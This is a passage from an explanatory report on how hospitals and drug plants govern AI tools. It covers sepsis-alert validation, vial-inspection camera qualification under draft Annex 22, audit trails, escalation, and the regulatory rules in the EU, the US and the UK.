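# Institutional controls for AI in hospitals and drug manufacturing: training, audit and escalation

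## AI-assisted decisions and the controls around them

Hospitals and drug manufacturers use artificial intelligence (AI) to flag patients who are getting worse, read scans, draft notes, inspect vials and write production documents. Usually a nurse, radiologist or quality officer acts on the output, or a machine acts on it under an approved procedure. An AI-assisted decision is one that a person or institution makes with an AI output among the inputs. Institutional controls on these decisions determine who approves a tool, who learns to use it, who checks its output, what the institution records, how it measures the tool's accuracy in use, and who can switch the tool off.

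### Three decisions, from input to outcome

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs, and delayed treatment can be fatal. A hospital's sepsis model uses heart rate, temperature, blood pressure, laboratory results and age from the patient's electronic health record to calculate a score, which it updates as new data arrive. When the score passes a threshold, an alert appears on a nurse's or doctor's screen. Someone then has to look at the patient and decide whether to draw blood cultures and start antibiotics or dismiss the alert.

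Two measures of alert quality are sensitivity, the share of true cases that the tool flags, and positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that are true cases. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and the model flags 120 patients, 30 of them correctly. Its sensitivity is 30 out of 50, or 60%, and its positive predictive value is 30 out of 120, or 25%. Staff answer 90 false alarms, and the model misses 20 patients with sepsis. Suppose a second hospital uses the same model, but only 25 in 1,000 of its patients develop sepsis. If the model still catches 60% of them and raises false alarms at the same rate among everyone else, its positive predictive value drops to about 14%, which means about six in seven alerts are false.

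On a filling line, an inspection machine spins each sealed vial so that any particles in the liquid move, photographs it, and passes or rejects it in a fraction of a second. Conventional machines mistake glare for cracks, and bubbles for particles. In Bioprocess Online's *Amgen's Deep Learning Approach To Vial Inspection* (2025), Jorge Delgado, a scientific director at the drug maker Amgen, cites estimates that up to 20% of acceptable product, and sometimes more, is rejected. If 1,000 of 100,000 vials are defective, a machine that catches 99% of the defects but rejects 20% of the good vials throws out 990 bad vials and 19,800 good ones. Only about 5% of the rejected vials are then defective, a figure known as the positive predictive value. A camera model trained on labelled images can reduce this waste, which costs money, but the danger is that it passes a defective vial that may be injected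 into a patient.

The machine sorts the vials without a person looking at each one first. People then compare the batch's reject rate with its limits and inspect a sample of the accepted vials by hand. Finally, the quality unit, the group with the authority to approve or reject procedures, records and batches, decides whether the batch may leave the plant.

A third kind of tool writes text. At MultiCare, a hospital network in the US Pacific Northwest, clinicians record conversations with the patient's permission and software drafts a note from them, according to the network's security chief, Jason Elrod, in IT Brew's *How to prepare for a healthcare AI audit*. Drug companies told regulators that they use or are exploring generative AI to draft regulatory submissions and technical documentation, according to the European Medicines Agency's *2025 AI Observatory report* (2026). Production procedures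 are a natural next use, but a riskier one, because operators may follow a wrong step for every batch until someone notices. Sensitivity and positive predictive value are poor measures of drafted text, because a draft has no threshold and its errors are omissions and inventions in text that still reads smoothly.

### Where errors get through

Things go wrong in four places, and each calls for a different control.

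The model itself can err. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cites an outside validation of a sepsis model that hospitals were already using, which found an area under the curve of 0.63. This is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The validation dates from 2021, and a newer model may well do better. Routine use had not revealed the weakness, because a nurse can recognise a single false alarm but nobody on a ward sees the overall rate.

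Local validation and performance audits address this. Local validation means testing a tool on the institution's own data and workflow before relying on it. A performance audit is a planned check of how accurate and safe the tool is in use. Audits are necessary even after a successful validation because of drift, a change in the inputs or in their relation to outcomes that can make a model less accurate over time. For example, a hospital may replace its laboratory analyser, or a plant may buy glass from a new supplier, and the model then receives data unlike the data it was trained on.

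A person can accept an AI's error because of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion despite contrary evidence. Training does not always prevent this. Sánchez describes a trial in which erroneous model advice misled physicians who had been trained in AI literacy. The control is human review, in which a qualified person checks an AI output before anyone acts on it, along with training in how to check it properly rather than simply sign it off. People can also make the opposite mistake. After enough false alarms, a nurse may dismiss a correct one. On the filling line, people can review only samples and the batch as a whole, so the plant has to test the camera more rigorously before putting it into use.

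An audit trail is a secure, time-stamped record of who or what created, changed or approved a piece of data. Without one, a hospital or drug plant may discover an error but be unable to reconstruct what happened. After a death from sepsis, a reviewer will want to know whether the alert fired, what the score was, which version of the model produced it, and who dismissed the alert and when. After a complaint about glass in a vial, the plant needs to know which model and threshold sorted that batch. An audit trail can also show which sentences in a signed note were drafted by software, since they look the same as the doctor's own.

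People who notice a problem may have no way to tell anyone who can act on it. Case escalation and incident escalation are easy to confuse. Case escalation passes one doubtful or urgent patient, output or batch to someone with more authority or expertise. Incident escalation passes a fault in the tool itself to those who can restrict, repair or suspend it. A nurse who is unsure about a flagged patient and calls a senior doctor is escalating a case. If the same nurse notices that the alerts have stopped since the laboratory changed its software, that is an incident, and the senior doctor is probably the wrong person to call. Most hospital staff know whom to call about a patient at night, but it is much less obvious whom to call about a problem with a model.

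### Why a drug plant and a hospital differ

Drug plants already have most of these controls because the law required them long before machine learning. Good manufacturing practice (GMP, or CGMP in US law) is the body of quality rules for making medicines. US regulations from 1978 require every plant to have a quality unit with the authority to reject a batch. When staff depart from an approved procedure, they record a deviation, investigate it, and take corrective and preventive action (CAPA). Plants can handle a malfunctioning camera through the same system with little difficulty.

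Adam Cross of the software company Octave writes in European Pharmaceutical Review that the last substantive update to the European annex on computerised systems was in 2011 and did not account for machine learning. A draft Annex 22, specific to AI, went through public consultation in 2025.

A hospital has no equivalent of the quality unit to check a clinical decision before it reaches the patient. Its main safeguard is the judgement of a licensed professional, who can usually overrule an alert without asking anybody. Accreditation is a second safeguard and has begun to cover AI. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, launched a certification for responsible use of AI in June 2026 (HIT Consultant, 2026). Device law is a third, but it covers only some of the software and applies mainly to the manufacturer.

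Hospitals and drug plants differ in their work as well as their law. A plant can quarantine a batch for a week while someone investigates, but a patient with suspected sepsis can't wait that long. A plant can also run vials with known defects through an inspection machine and count how many it catches. A hospital learns late, and sometimes never, whether an alert was right, because treatment starts before the diagnosis is firm. If early antibiotics stop an infection from becoming sepsis, the alert that prompted them looks like a false alarm in the data. Accuracy is therefore harder to measure in hospitals, which also inherited a weaker system for dealing with that problem.

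### How widely each sector uses AI

Hospitals are well past the experimental stage, at least with AI tools that write. KLAS Research, which surveys buyers of healthcare software, drew on 1,742 organisations for its 2025 report. TechTarget's *KLAS* puts the share using "ambient" tools, which draft notes from recorded conversations, at 79%. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) reports a lower figure, based on customer data held by Epic, the largest US supplier of electronic health records. In June 2025, 1,744 of the 2,784 hospitals on Epic, or 62.6%, belonged to a health system that had installed such a tool or was installing one. Even this figure may overstate adoption, since it treats every hospital in a system as having whatever the system had bought. After adjustment for other differences, adoption was 70.2% among nonprofit hospitals and 28.8% among for-profit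 ones.

Eliciting Insights' survey of 120 US health systems, *Health Systems Accelerate AI Adoption, with 67% Increase in Multi-Solution Deployment* (2026), found 68% adoption of note-taking tools. Its headline figure of 75% for any AI includes health systems that only plan to start using it.

Predictive models, the older kind, remain common. In the American Hospital Association's 2024 survey, 71% of hospitals had them in the health record. *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*, from Becker's Hospital Review, gives the same survey's figure for generative AI in the record as 31.5%. Individual doctors may be moving faster than their employers. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that more than half of US physicians now use AI daily, based on a survey by Doximity, an online network for doctors. Few of them have clear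 rules for it, according to Doximity's own headline.

Drug manufacturing lags behind, and the data on it are weaker. Canzoneri, Heesakkers and colleagues (2025), in *Pharma 4.0*, describe a survey that the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering ran from late 2024 to early 2025. Of 19 technologies, AI had the most pilot projects but relatively few implementations at any scale. Respondents also saw validation as increasingly complex, which Canzoneri and colleagues think is likely a result of the AI pilots. Indian Pharma Post (2026) reports a mid-2026 survey of 157 pharmaceutical professionals by the analytics firm GlobalData, in which 34% said their organisations had AI in place for particular functions and another 25% said they were at the pilot stage. But those functions include work outside manufacturing, such as drug discovery, clinical trials and medical writing. Closer to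 manufacturing, an undated survey by ZenQMS, which sells quality-management software, found that 10% of 100 life-sciences quality teams were using AI in quality operations. None of these surveys isolates vial inspection, so the adoption rate of camera models is unknown.

### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, divides responsibilities in both sectors between the provider and the deployer of an AI system. The provider develops the system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system in its professional work. When a hospital buys a sepsis model, the vendor is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. A hospital that builds its own model and uses it on its wards is both provider and deployer. A buyer that substantially modifies a high-risk system can also become a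 provider.

The Act imposes its heaviest duties on providers and deployers of systems it classes as high-risk. The provider must manage risks, document the system, design it so that people can oversee it, and have its conformity assessed. The deployer's duties are similar to the controls described above. It must follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to exercise it, monitor the system, tell the provider about serious incidents, suspend use if it has reason to suspect a serious risk, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months.

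Most of that does not apply yet. According to the European Medicines Agency, the bans on certain uses and the duty of AI literacy took effect in February 2025, and the rules for general-purpose models in August 2025. The high-risk duties were due from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The 2027 date applies to stand-alone systems in fields that the Act lists, including the triage of emergency patients. The 2028 date applies to AI in products that have their own EU safety law, which included medical devices in the Act as first passed. A sepsis model that qualifies as a medical device would therefore most likely fall under the 2028 date. The vial camera does not obviously belong to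 either group, so GMP is the law that matters for it.

### What would show that a control works

An institution can easily prove that it has a control by producing committee minutes, a training register or an audit schedule. Surveys also mostly measure whether controls exist. In Becker's Hospital Review's *AI adoption is outpacing health system governance*, nearly 70% of health-system finance chiefs reported some governance structure for AI in 2025, up from 40% a year before. In the 2024 hospital survey, 79% of hospitals with predictive models said that they evaluate or monitor at least some of them after they go live. These figures are useful, but they don't show whether the controls work, since a committee can meet every month without stopping anything.

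The evidence that a control works is that fewer harmful errors occur with it than without it. The model's accuracy is not a substitute for that evidence. In an older trial that Sánchez reviews, GPT-4 alone scored 92% on diagnostic cases, while physicians with access to it scored 76% and physicians without it 74%. Most of the model's advantage did not carry over to the physicians' decisions. Planting errors is a useful partial test of a control. An auditor puts known mistakes into draft notes, or cracked vials into a batch, and counts how many the reviewers catch. This shows whether the check can catch an error, though people may look harder when they suspect a test.

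Measuring harm directly requires large studies. The Swedish MASAI trial, also in Sánchez's review, randomised 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard reading of their mammograms. AI-supported reading found more cancers, 6.4 against 5.0 per 1,000 women. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds, which include those that readers had missed, occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. This result established only that AI support was no worse than standard reading by the trial's preset margin. MASAI tested the whole way of working, software and readers together, rather than any single control within it.

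It is also hard to show that a single control works. Suppose that one draft note in 1,000 contains an error that would harm a patient, and that a new review step halves the rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a hospital would need about 47,000 notes with the step and another 47,000 without it, and someone would have to read them all closely enough to find the errors.

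## Approving and assigning responsibility for AI tools in a hospital

A poor AI tool is easiest to stop before anyone relies on it. After that, removing it means changing how a ward works, and the people who chose it have a reason to defend it. Approval therefore works best as a series of decisions, with more patients exposed to the tool at each step. US hospitals choose their own steps and decision-makers. The following arrangement can work for a hospital with a central AI committee.

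| Step | Who decides | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Head of AI or information officer | Whether the product counts as an AI tool, and where it runs |
| Clinical owner | Chief medical or nursing officer | Who answers for its use with patients |
| Risk tier | Committee, on the owner's proposal | How much testing it needs |
| Vendor evidence | Committee, with purchasing and security staff | Whether it deserves the hospital's time |
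| Local validation | Committee, on the analysts' report | Whether it is accurate enough on the hospital's own patients |
| Silent running | Committee and owner | Whether it works on live data, and at what threshold |
| Limited release | Owner and ward managers | Which wards go first, and for how long |
| Full release | Committee, with an executive's signature for the top tier | Whether to extend it, and when to withdraw it |

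### From inventory to full release

An inventory lists each tool with its vendor, version, data sources, users and owner. Compiling one is difficult because many AI features come with software the hospital already has, and an update can add more. Mount Sinai, a health system in New York City, has more than 100 live uses of AI. It built about a third of them itself, according to TechTarget's *As AI tools multiply, health systems are centralizing AI management*. The others include features of its health record system, imaging tools and billing software.

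The clinical owner should be a doctor or nurse, because the IT department can tell whether a sepsis model is running but not whether its alert threshold suits a surgical ward. The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy (2026) recommends that health systems define ownership and accountability for a tool's entire life. People change jobs, so the inventory should list the owner's post and a deputy as well as the owner's name.

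The risk tier depends on how close the tool is to a decision about a patient and what happens if it performs badly. A sepsis alert belongs in the top tier and a scheduling tool near the bottom. Note-drafting software is harder to place. Joint Commission and CHAI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, the main US guidance, groups documentation tools with administrative ones that need only periodic checks. That seems too lenient for software that can put a wrong dose into a note another doctor will act on.

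The hospital should question the vendor before signing a contract, because it will have much less bargaining power afterward. It should ask how the vendor tested the tool, on which populations, and whether the vendor will validate it on patients like the hospital's own. A model card, a standard summary of a tool's intended use and known limits, covers some of this. The contract should also state who monitors the tool and how the vendor will announce changes to the model.

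Local validation usually starts with analysts running the tool on past patient records and comparing its alerts with the known diagnoses. The number of true cases limits how precisely they can estimate the share the tool catches. For the invented sepsis model that catches 30 of 50 cases, a test on 1,000 patients has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points (at the usual 95% level), so the hospital can't tell whether the model catches under half of cases or nearly three-quarters. With 400 cases, which would take 8,000 patients, the margin shrinks to about 5 points.

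Testing for bias takes even more data. If one in ten of those 400 cases comes from a minority group, the estimate for that group is based on only 40 patients and has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. With so few patients, a hospital could easily miss a real difference between groups and honestly report that it found none.

In silent running, the tool reads live data and scores current patients, but nobody on the wards sees the scores. Analysts store each score with its time and later compare it with what happened to the patient. This exposes faults that tests on past records can miss. For example, a blood result with a collection time of 8 a.m. may not have reached the record until 10 a.m., so a model that seemed to be two hours ahead of the nurses in tests on old data may have no lead in practice. Silent running also gives a cleaner measure of accuracy than any later audit,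 because an alert that nobody sees can't change a patient's treatment.

It also gives the hospital an estimate of the workload. At 120 alerts per 1,000 patients, a hospital with 20,000 admissions a year would get six or seven alerts a day, one or two of them correct. If each takes ten minutes to check, nurses would spend a little over an hour a day checking them. If the wards can't spare that time, the committee can raise the threshold before staff get used to the original one, but the tool would then miss more cases.

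Before silent running starts, the hospital needs to decide what to do if the tool flags a patient whom nobody is treating. If analysts look at scores only after patients have gone home, the warnings can't influence care and distort the measurement, but some correct ones will be seen too late to act on. If someone watches the scores live, that person needs instructions on when to call the ward, and the test is no longer fully silent.

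Silent running can't show how staff will respond to the alerts, so the next step is to release the tool on one or two wards for a fixed period. The hospital can then count how many alerts staff dismiss and how quickly they act on the others. If it adds more wards in random order, it can compare wards that have the tool with wards still waiting for it. This costs little extra and probably gives the best evidence a single health system can get on whether a tool helps its patients.

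The committee should write the conditions for withdrawal before full release, while nobody has much stake in keeping the tool. For the sepsis model, these conditions might be a positive predictive value below 15% for two consecutive months, a whole day without an alert, or a change to the model that the vendor didn't announce. The same document should name who can switch the tool off at night and say what the wards will do without it. Performance audits and incident reports then show whether the conditions have been met.

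### The Joint Commission guidance and its certificate

The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a membership body of health systems, patient groups, academics and companies, issued their guidance on 17 September 2025, according to a law firm's summary, Katten's *New Joint Commission Guidance On The Use Of Artificial Intelligence In Healthcare*. It has seven elements:

- written AI policies and a structure for governing AI
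- privacy for patients, and openness with them about AI in their care
- security for data, with contractual limits on what vendors may do with it
- continuing checks on the quality of each tool
- voluntary reports of safety events to an outside body, without the hospital's name
- assessment of risks and bias
- education for all staff and specific training for each tool's users

The Joint Commission and CHAI recommend that someone with technical expertise lead AI governance, and that the hospital's board receive regular updates on AI use and its outcomes. The governing group can be an existing committee, and can include executives, clinicians, staff from compliance, IT, security and patient safety, and representatives of affected patients and employees. The guidance sets no accuracy threshold, minimum sample or required period of silent running, and many of its recommendations carry qualifiers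 such as "when possible" and "as appropriate". This makes it usable in both small clinics and teaching hospitals, but two hospitals can follow it while doing very different amounts of testing.

On 27 May 2026, CHAI (2026) released eight playbooks with baseline controls, examples and templates. They cover AI policy, organisational structures, resources, lifecycle management, risk and impact assessment, data, third parties, and education. Healthcare Dive reports that one explains how to set up a governance committee and a framework for assessing tools. The playbooks prepare hospitals for the voluntary certification that the Joint Commission launched in June.

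The standards for the Joint Commission's voluntary AI certification cover five areas: governance, data management, risk and bias reduction, monitoring and validation, and transparency with training (Healthcare Innovation, *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*). Applicants don't need Joint Commission accreditation (Fierce Healthcare, *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*). Reviewers may check whether an applicant has written policies on permitted and prohibited uses of AI, or a plan for finding and reducing bias (Digital Health Insights, *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification*, 2026).

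The certificate applies to the organisation, and the Joint Commission does not use it to evaluate individual products or decide which uses are appropriate, as the law firm Hooper Lundy points out. A certified hospital has shown that it has a process for judging a tool such as a sepsis model, but the model may still be inaccurate, and predicting sepsis on a particular ward may still be a bad idea. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey network, announced in July that it was the first health system to earn the certificate. Its announcement lists the domains the Joint Commission reviewed but not how many tools the network has rejected, changed or withdrawn, which would be more informative.

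### Central committee or departmental review

A central committee applies one standard, brings scarce expertise together and is somewhat independent of the department that wants the tool. It is also well placed to review tools that several departments will share, such as a sepsis model for emergency, surgical and intensive care staff. But it can delay approvals, and its members may know little about specialized work such as reading retinal scans. Departments know their own work and can move faster, but they tend to be judging tools that their own colleagues have championed, and each may apply a different test.

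Hospitals most often put task forces or committees and the leaders of divisions and departments in charge of evaluating predictive AI, according to a 2024 survey reported by Healthcare Dive. Nearly three-quarters of hospitals said that several entities were accountable, and a quarter named four or more. Shared responsibility is fine if each entity has a defined decision to make. Otherwise, each can assume that another has done the testing.

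The volume of new tools makes a purely central system hard to sustain. Inova, a health system in Virginia, has about 70 AI features in use and adds 12 or more each month, its chief data and AI officer, Jon McManus, told TechTarget. At that pace, the inventory would triple within a year. A committee that met for two hours a month could spend at most ten minutes on each new feature, even if it never reviewed the existing ones.

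Risk tiers greatly reduce the staff time needed for reviews. If, for illustration, a full review takes 60 staff hours and a light one takes 4, full reviews of 144 new features a year would need 8,640 hours, or nearly five full-time employees. If only a fifth of the features need a full review and the rest get a light one, the total drops to about 2,200 hours, or a little over one employee. This saving depends on putting tools in the right tier, so the committee should assign the tiers itself and leave the light reviews to departments.

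Mount Sinai has something close to this. A dedicated team, the assurance lab, tests higher-risk tools for performance, bias and unintended harm before deployment, then makes a recommendation to the governance team, so different people test and approve a tool. The work is labour-intensive, since staff may have to map the workflow, design an evaluation, run it and set up monitoring for a single tool.

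Both health systems are trying software from Signal 1 to reduce that labour. Inova, which previously kept its records in Word documents and spreadsheets, worked with Signal 1 for about ten months on standard sets of measures. McManus, a co-developer of the product, estimates that these cover about 95% of what a typical tool needs. Mount Sinai was about six weeks into its own trial when TechTarget spoke to it, and planned to start with four different tools. Before expanding its use of the software, it will check whether the software matches its existing process, the same kind of test it applies to clinical AI.

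### How many hospitals test their tools

In a 2025 *Health Affairs* study, Paige Nong and colleagues analysed responses from 2,425 hospitals to a 2023 American Hospital Association survey, according to the University of Minnesota. About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested models for accuracy on their own health system's data and 44% had tested them for bias, figures that Healthcare Dive also reports.

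The 2024 figures are higher. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025) reports that 82% of hospitals with predictive AI evaluated it for accuracy and 74% for bias. Some of the increase may be real, but the two sets of figures probably don't measure the same thing. Nong and colleagues counted only tests on a hospital's own data, and the 2024 figures aren't limited to those tests. The US government's health IT office, ASTP (2025), adds that fewer hospitals evaluated all or most of their models, so the 82% can include hospitals that tested only a few.

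These figures are also self-reported. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* explains that the chief information officer typically completes the survey and that participation is voluntary. Hospitals with progress to report may be more willing to answer. The evaluation figures also cover predictive models, while *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* indicates, from the Association's 2025 survey, that hospitals now use generative AI more widely. The figures don't show how many hospitals test their note-drafting tools on their own consultations, which is arguably now the more pressing question.

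It is harder to establish whether any of this governance makes patients safer. The Joint Commission and CHAI list improved patient outcomes among the benefits of following their guidance, reasoning that governance creates accountability and accountability leads to safer use. This is plausible, but the guidance gives no outcome data to support it. The announcements of the playbooks and the certificate, and the hospital surveys, also do not compare outcomes at hospitals with and without these structures.

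Simply comparing hospitals with and without AI committees would be misleading. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports from Nong's study that local testing was more common at hospitals that had higher margins, belonged to larger systems or built their own models. Such hospitals may get better results for reasons unrelated to AI committees. A fairer study would introduce the review process at one system's hospitals at different times, in random order, and count harmful errors before and after. Without such a study, a hospital can still record how often a review step led it to reject a tool or change a threshold. A committee that has approved every tool may have seen only good ones, though this is hard to believe after fifty tools.

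### What a small hospital can do

A hospital with 2,000 admissions a year and the same sepsis rate as before would see 100 cases annually. After a year of testing, its estimate of the model's sensitivity would still have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Reaching 400 cases would take four years, and by then the vendor would probably have replaced the model. Nong and her team suggested that some hospitals skip thorough evaluation because of cost or a lack of technical capacity, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. The smallest hospitals would have too few cases even with unlimited funding.

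Small hospitals with similar patients and the same model can pool their data for a single validation, or rely on a larger hospital's results if its patients are similar enough. Each should still do a short silent run, because a broken data feed usually shows up within days and doesn't take hundreds of cases to detect. They can also require the vendor to help with local validation as a condition of purchase.

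An existing quality or patient-safety committee can approve AI tools. CHAI's playbooks and tools are free to any healthcare organisation, according to CHCANYS (2026), an association of community health centres in New York State. *AI Governance*, from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), draws on the leaders of ten healthcare organisations and notes how little practical guidance exists for those without a dedicated AI team. Even with free templates, a hospital still needs an analyst to fill them in. A small hospital may do better to run three tools it can supervise than fifteen it can't, and to wait until a comparable hospital has tested a high-risk tool before using it. If the tool works, though, patients miss its benefits in the meantime.

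### Chatbots that nobody approved

A hospital's inventory of AI tools doesn't include the ones staff bring in themselves. A doctor short of time can paste a patient's history into a public chatbot and ask for a discharge summary. The hospital hasn't tested the chatbot for that job, and the hospital's audit trail won't show which sentences the chatbot wrote. The doctor may also have sent the patient's details to a company with no duty to the hospital. Under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, a hospital generally needs a contract called a business associate agreement before a vendor handles identifiable records on its behalf.

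Joint Commission president Jonathan Perlin says more than 80% of physicians use AI professionally, Digital Health Insights reports. Some presumably use tools that their hospitals have never reviewed.

Security staff can look for unapproved AI use in web traffic logs, which record visits to chatbot sites from hospital computers. Data-loss-prevention software can flag or block text that contains names or record numbers. Expense claims for subscriptions and lists of installed browser extensions may reveal more. All of these methods miss AI use on personal phones connected to mobile networks, so they give only a minimum count. An anonymous staff survey can fill part of the gap if staff trust that it is anonymous.

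Blocking unapproved chatbot sites is easy, but it probably moves some of the use onto phones, where the hospital can't detect it. A hospital has a better chance of limiting unapproved use if it also offers an approved chatbot under a proper contract and tells staff which tasks and data they may use it for. If staff rely heavily on an unapproved tool for one task, such as writing letters to patients, the committee can use that information to decide what to review next.

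### The UK's planned rules

The UK is moving towards more explicit duties for hospitals. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) published its recommendations on 10 September, and the government accepted all 44 on 6 October, according to Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026). The first 23 cover how products are regulated over their lifetime, and several of the others apply directly to hospitals. Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare* lists recommendation 28, on dividing responsibilities between manufacturer and provider by contract; 30, on national leadership for AI readiness; and 33, on staff training by healthcare providers.

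The contract recommendation addresses who is responsible for an AI tool after deployment. The Commission fears that without clear terms, frontline staff will be "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities", as HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports. Health departments are also to develop an "AI readiness toolbox" that providers can use to assess their readiness and plan their risk controls and governance.

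In March 2026 the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare discussed accrediting providers with high readiness so that they could offer earlier access to AI systems (*Summary Minutes Sixth Meeting of National Commission into the Regulation of AI*, 2026). The final recommendations include staged authorisation of new products, possibly through partnerships with providers that can demonstrate readiness. Either arrangement would give hospitals a practical reason to build these structures.

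None of this has changed the law yet, as the law firm Burges Salmon notes in *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026). The government has promised a preliminary implementation plan by the end of 2026 and a detailed one by spring 2027, according to the Brazilian news report *Reino Unido vai monitorar dispositivos médicos baseados em IA* (2026).

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK regulator, has confirmed that it does not treat software as a medical device if the software only transcribes or summarises consultations, drafts letters or suggests codes for a clinician to review. The hospital's own approval process may be the only independent check on these products before clinicians start using them. Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026) reports that the MHRA has also begun a partnership with Manchester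 University NHS Foundation Trust to test health technologies, including AI-enabled devices, in routine care. The partners plan to share the lessons across the health service, which could spare smaller hospitals some of the testing they can't do alone.

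## Qualifying an AI model for use in drug manufacturing

Unlike a hospital, a drug plant can make its own test cases, for instance by cracking vials or putting glass splinters or fibres in them. To qualify a model for one defined use, the plant collects results from such tests, and its quality unit decides whether they are good enough.

*Annex 22*, a six-page draft annex to the EU's GMP guidelines, is probably the most specific official procedure so far for qualifying an AI model. The European Commission and PIC/S, an international body of medicines inspectorates, put it out for consultation in July 2025. According to Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, an inspectors' working group at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) wrote it with PIC/S, while the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the UK's MHRA observed. It was still a draft on 4 November 2026,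 when Pharmaceutical Online published *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, a column by the compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari. Plants don't have to follow it yet, and its wording may change.

The draft covers models in critical GMP applications, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. A model must be static, so it doesn't learn while in use, and deterministic, so the same input always produces the same output. A vial camera whose software stays fixed after training can meet both conditions. Chatbots usually don't meet them, and the draft rules out language models for critical uses.

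### Defining the task and the pass mark

First, a process expert who knows the filling line well describes the model's intended use and every kind of input it will receive, including rare ones. For a vial camera, this might be clear 10 ml vials from two glass suppliers, filled with a colourless liquid and moving at the line's full speed. The expert would list the defects (such as cracks, glass particles, fibres, crooked stoppers and damaged seals) and the harmless things that resemble them, like bubbles and glare. The description should also include what the camera can't handle, for example amber glass. The plant has to approve the description before testing starts so that it can't later narrow the task to whatever the model happened to do well.

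The expert then divides the inputs into subgroups, for instance by defect type, severity, site or machine, because a good average can hide a serious weakness. If a test uses 450 cracked vials and 50 with fibres, a camera that detects all the cracked vials but only 20 of those with fibres detects 94% overall, even though it misses 60% of the vials with fibres.

The acceptance criteria are the scores the model must reach. For a camera, these would include its sensitivity and its specificity (the share of good vials it passes). Under the draft, the criteria should be at least as high as the performance of the process the model replaces, so the plant has to know how well its current inspection works. Drapeau argues that most organisations have never measured the error rate of the human process they are automating.

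Comparing a machine with human staff is easier in vial inspection than in most other work, because the industry has long had a method called the Knapp test. Inspectors examine a mixed set of good and defective vials many times, without knowing which are which, and the plant records how often they reject each vial. The vials they reject at least 70% of the time form the "reject zone". A new machine has to reject the vials in that zone at least as reliably as the inspectors do. Plants probably have no comparable test of how their staff classify deviations or review batch records.

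The draft doesn't specify what happens if a camera catches more cracks than the inspectors but fewer fibres. The safer reading applies the rule to each defect type separately, because catching a crack in one vial doesn't protect a patient injected with a fibre from another.

### How many defective vials to test

The draft requires enough test data for "adequate statistical confidence" but gives no number. Suppose the plant wants to be 95% confident that its camera catches more than 90% of cracked vials. A camera that catches exactly 90% would have a 0.9^29 chance, or about 4.7%, of catching 29 cracked vials in a row. Catching all 29 in a test would therefore give the plant 95% confidence. With 28 vials the chance is 5.2%, just above the 5% limit.

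Requiring a perfect score can fail a very good camera, though. A camera that catches 99% of cracked vials has about a one in four chance of missing at least one of the 29. If there are five defect types and each needs its own 29 vials, a camera this accurate on all five fails at least one of the tests about 77% of the time. The plant can allow some misses if it tests more vials. Allowing one miss requires 46 vials, the smallest number at which a camera with a true detection rate of 90%, as still assumed here, has less than a 5% chance of missing at most one.

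| Misses allowed per defect type | Vials needed per type | Vials needed for five types | Chance that a camera catching 99% passes all five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 145 | 23% |
| 1 | 46 | 230 | 67% |
| 2 | 61 | 305 | 89% |
| 3 | 76 | 380 | 96% |

The plant has to choose a row before it starts testing. If it tests 29 vials and plans to add 17 more to reach the next row if the camera misses one, a camera with a true detection rate of 90% has about a 7% chance of passing.

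Each row gives 95% confidence for a single defect type. To be 95% confident about all five together, the plant can test each type at 99% confidence. This takes 44 vials per type with no misses, or 220 vials in total. Splitting cracks into hairline and large ones adds a sixth type.

A higher pass mark also requires many more cracked vials. With no misses allowed, the plant needs 59 to show a detection rate above 95% and 299 to show a rate above 99%. If its current inspection catches 97% of cracks, a pass mark of 90% breaks the rule against a drop in performance. To show that the camera does better than 97%, the plant needs 99 cracked vials with no misses.

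The 29 defective vials have to be different vials, because running one cracked vial past the camera 29 times shows only that the camera is consistent about that vial. Their defects also have to resemble those the line produces. A crack made on purpose in a workshop may be longer and easier to see than one caused by a worn conveyor, so a camera could pass the test and still miss the cracks that occur in production.

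Finally, the plant needs good vials to measure waste. If the camera wrongly rejects 30 of 1,000 good vials, the plant can estimate the false rejection rate at 3%, give or take about one percentage point. That would be much lower than the 20% that some conventional machines reject.

### Keeping test vials away from training

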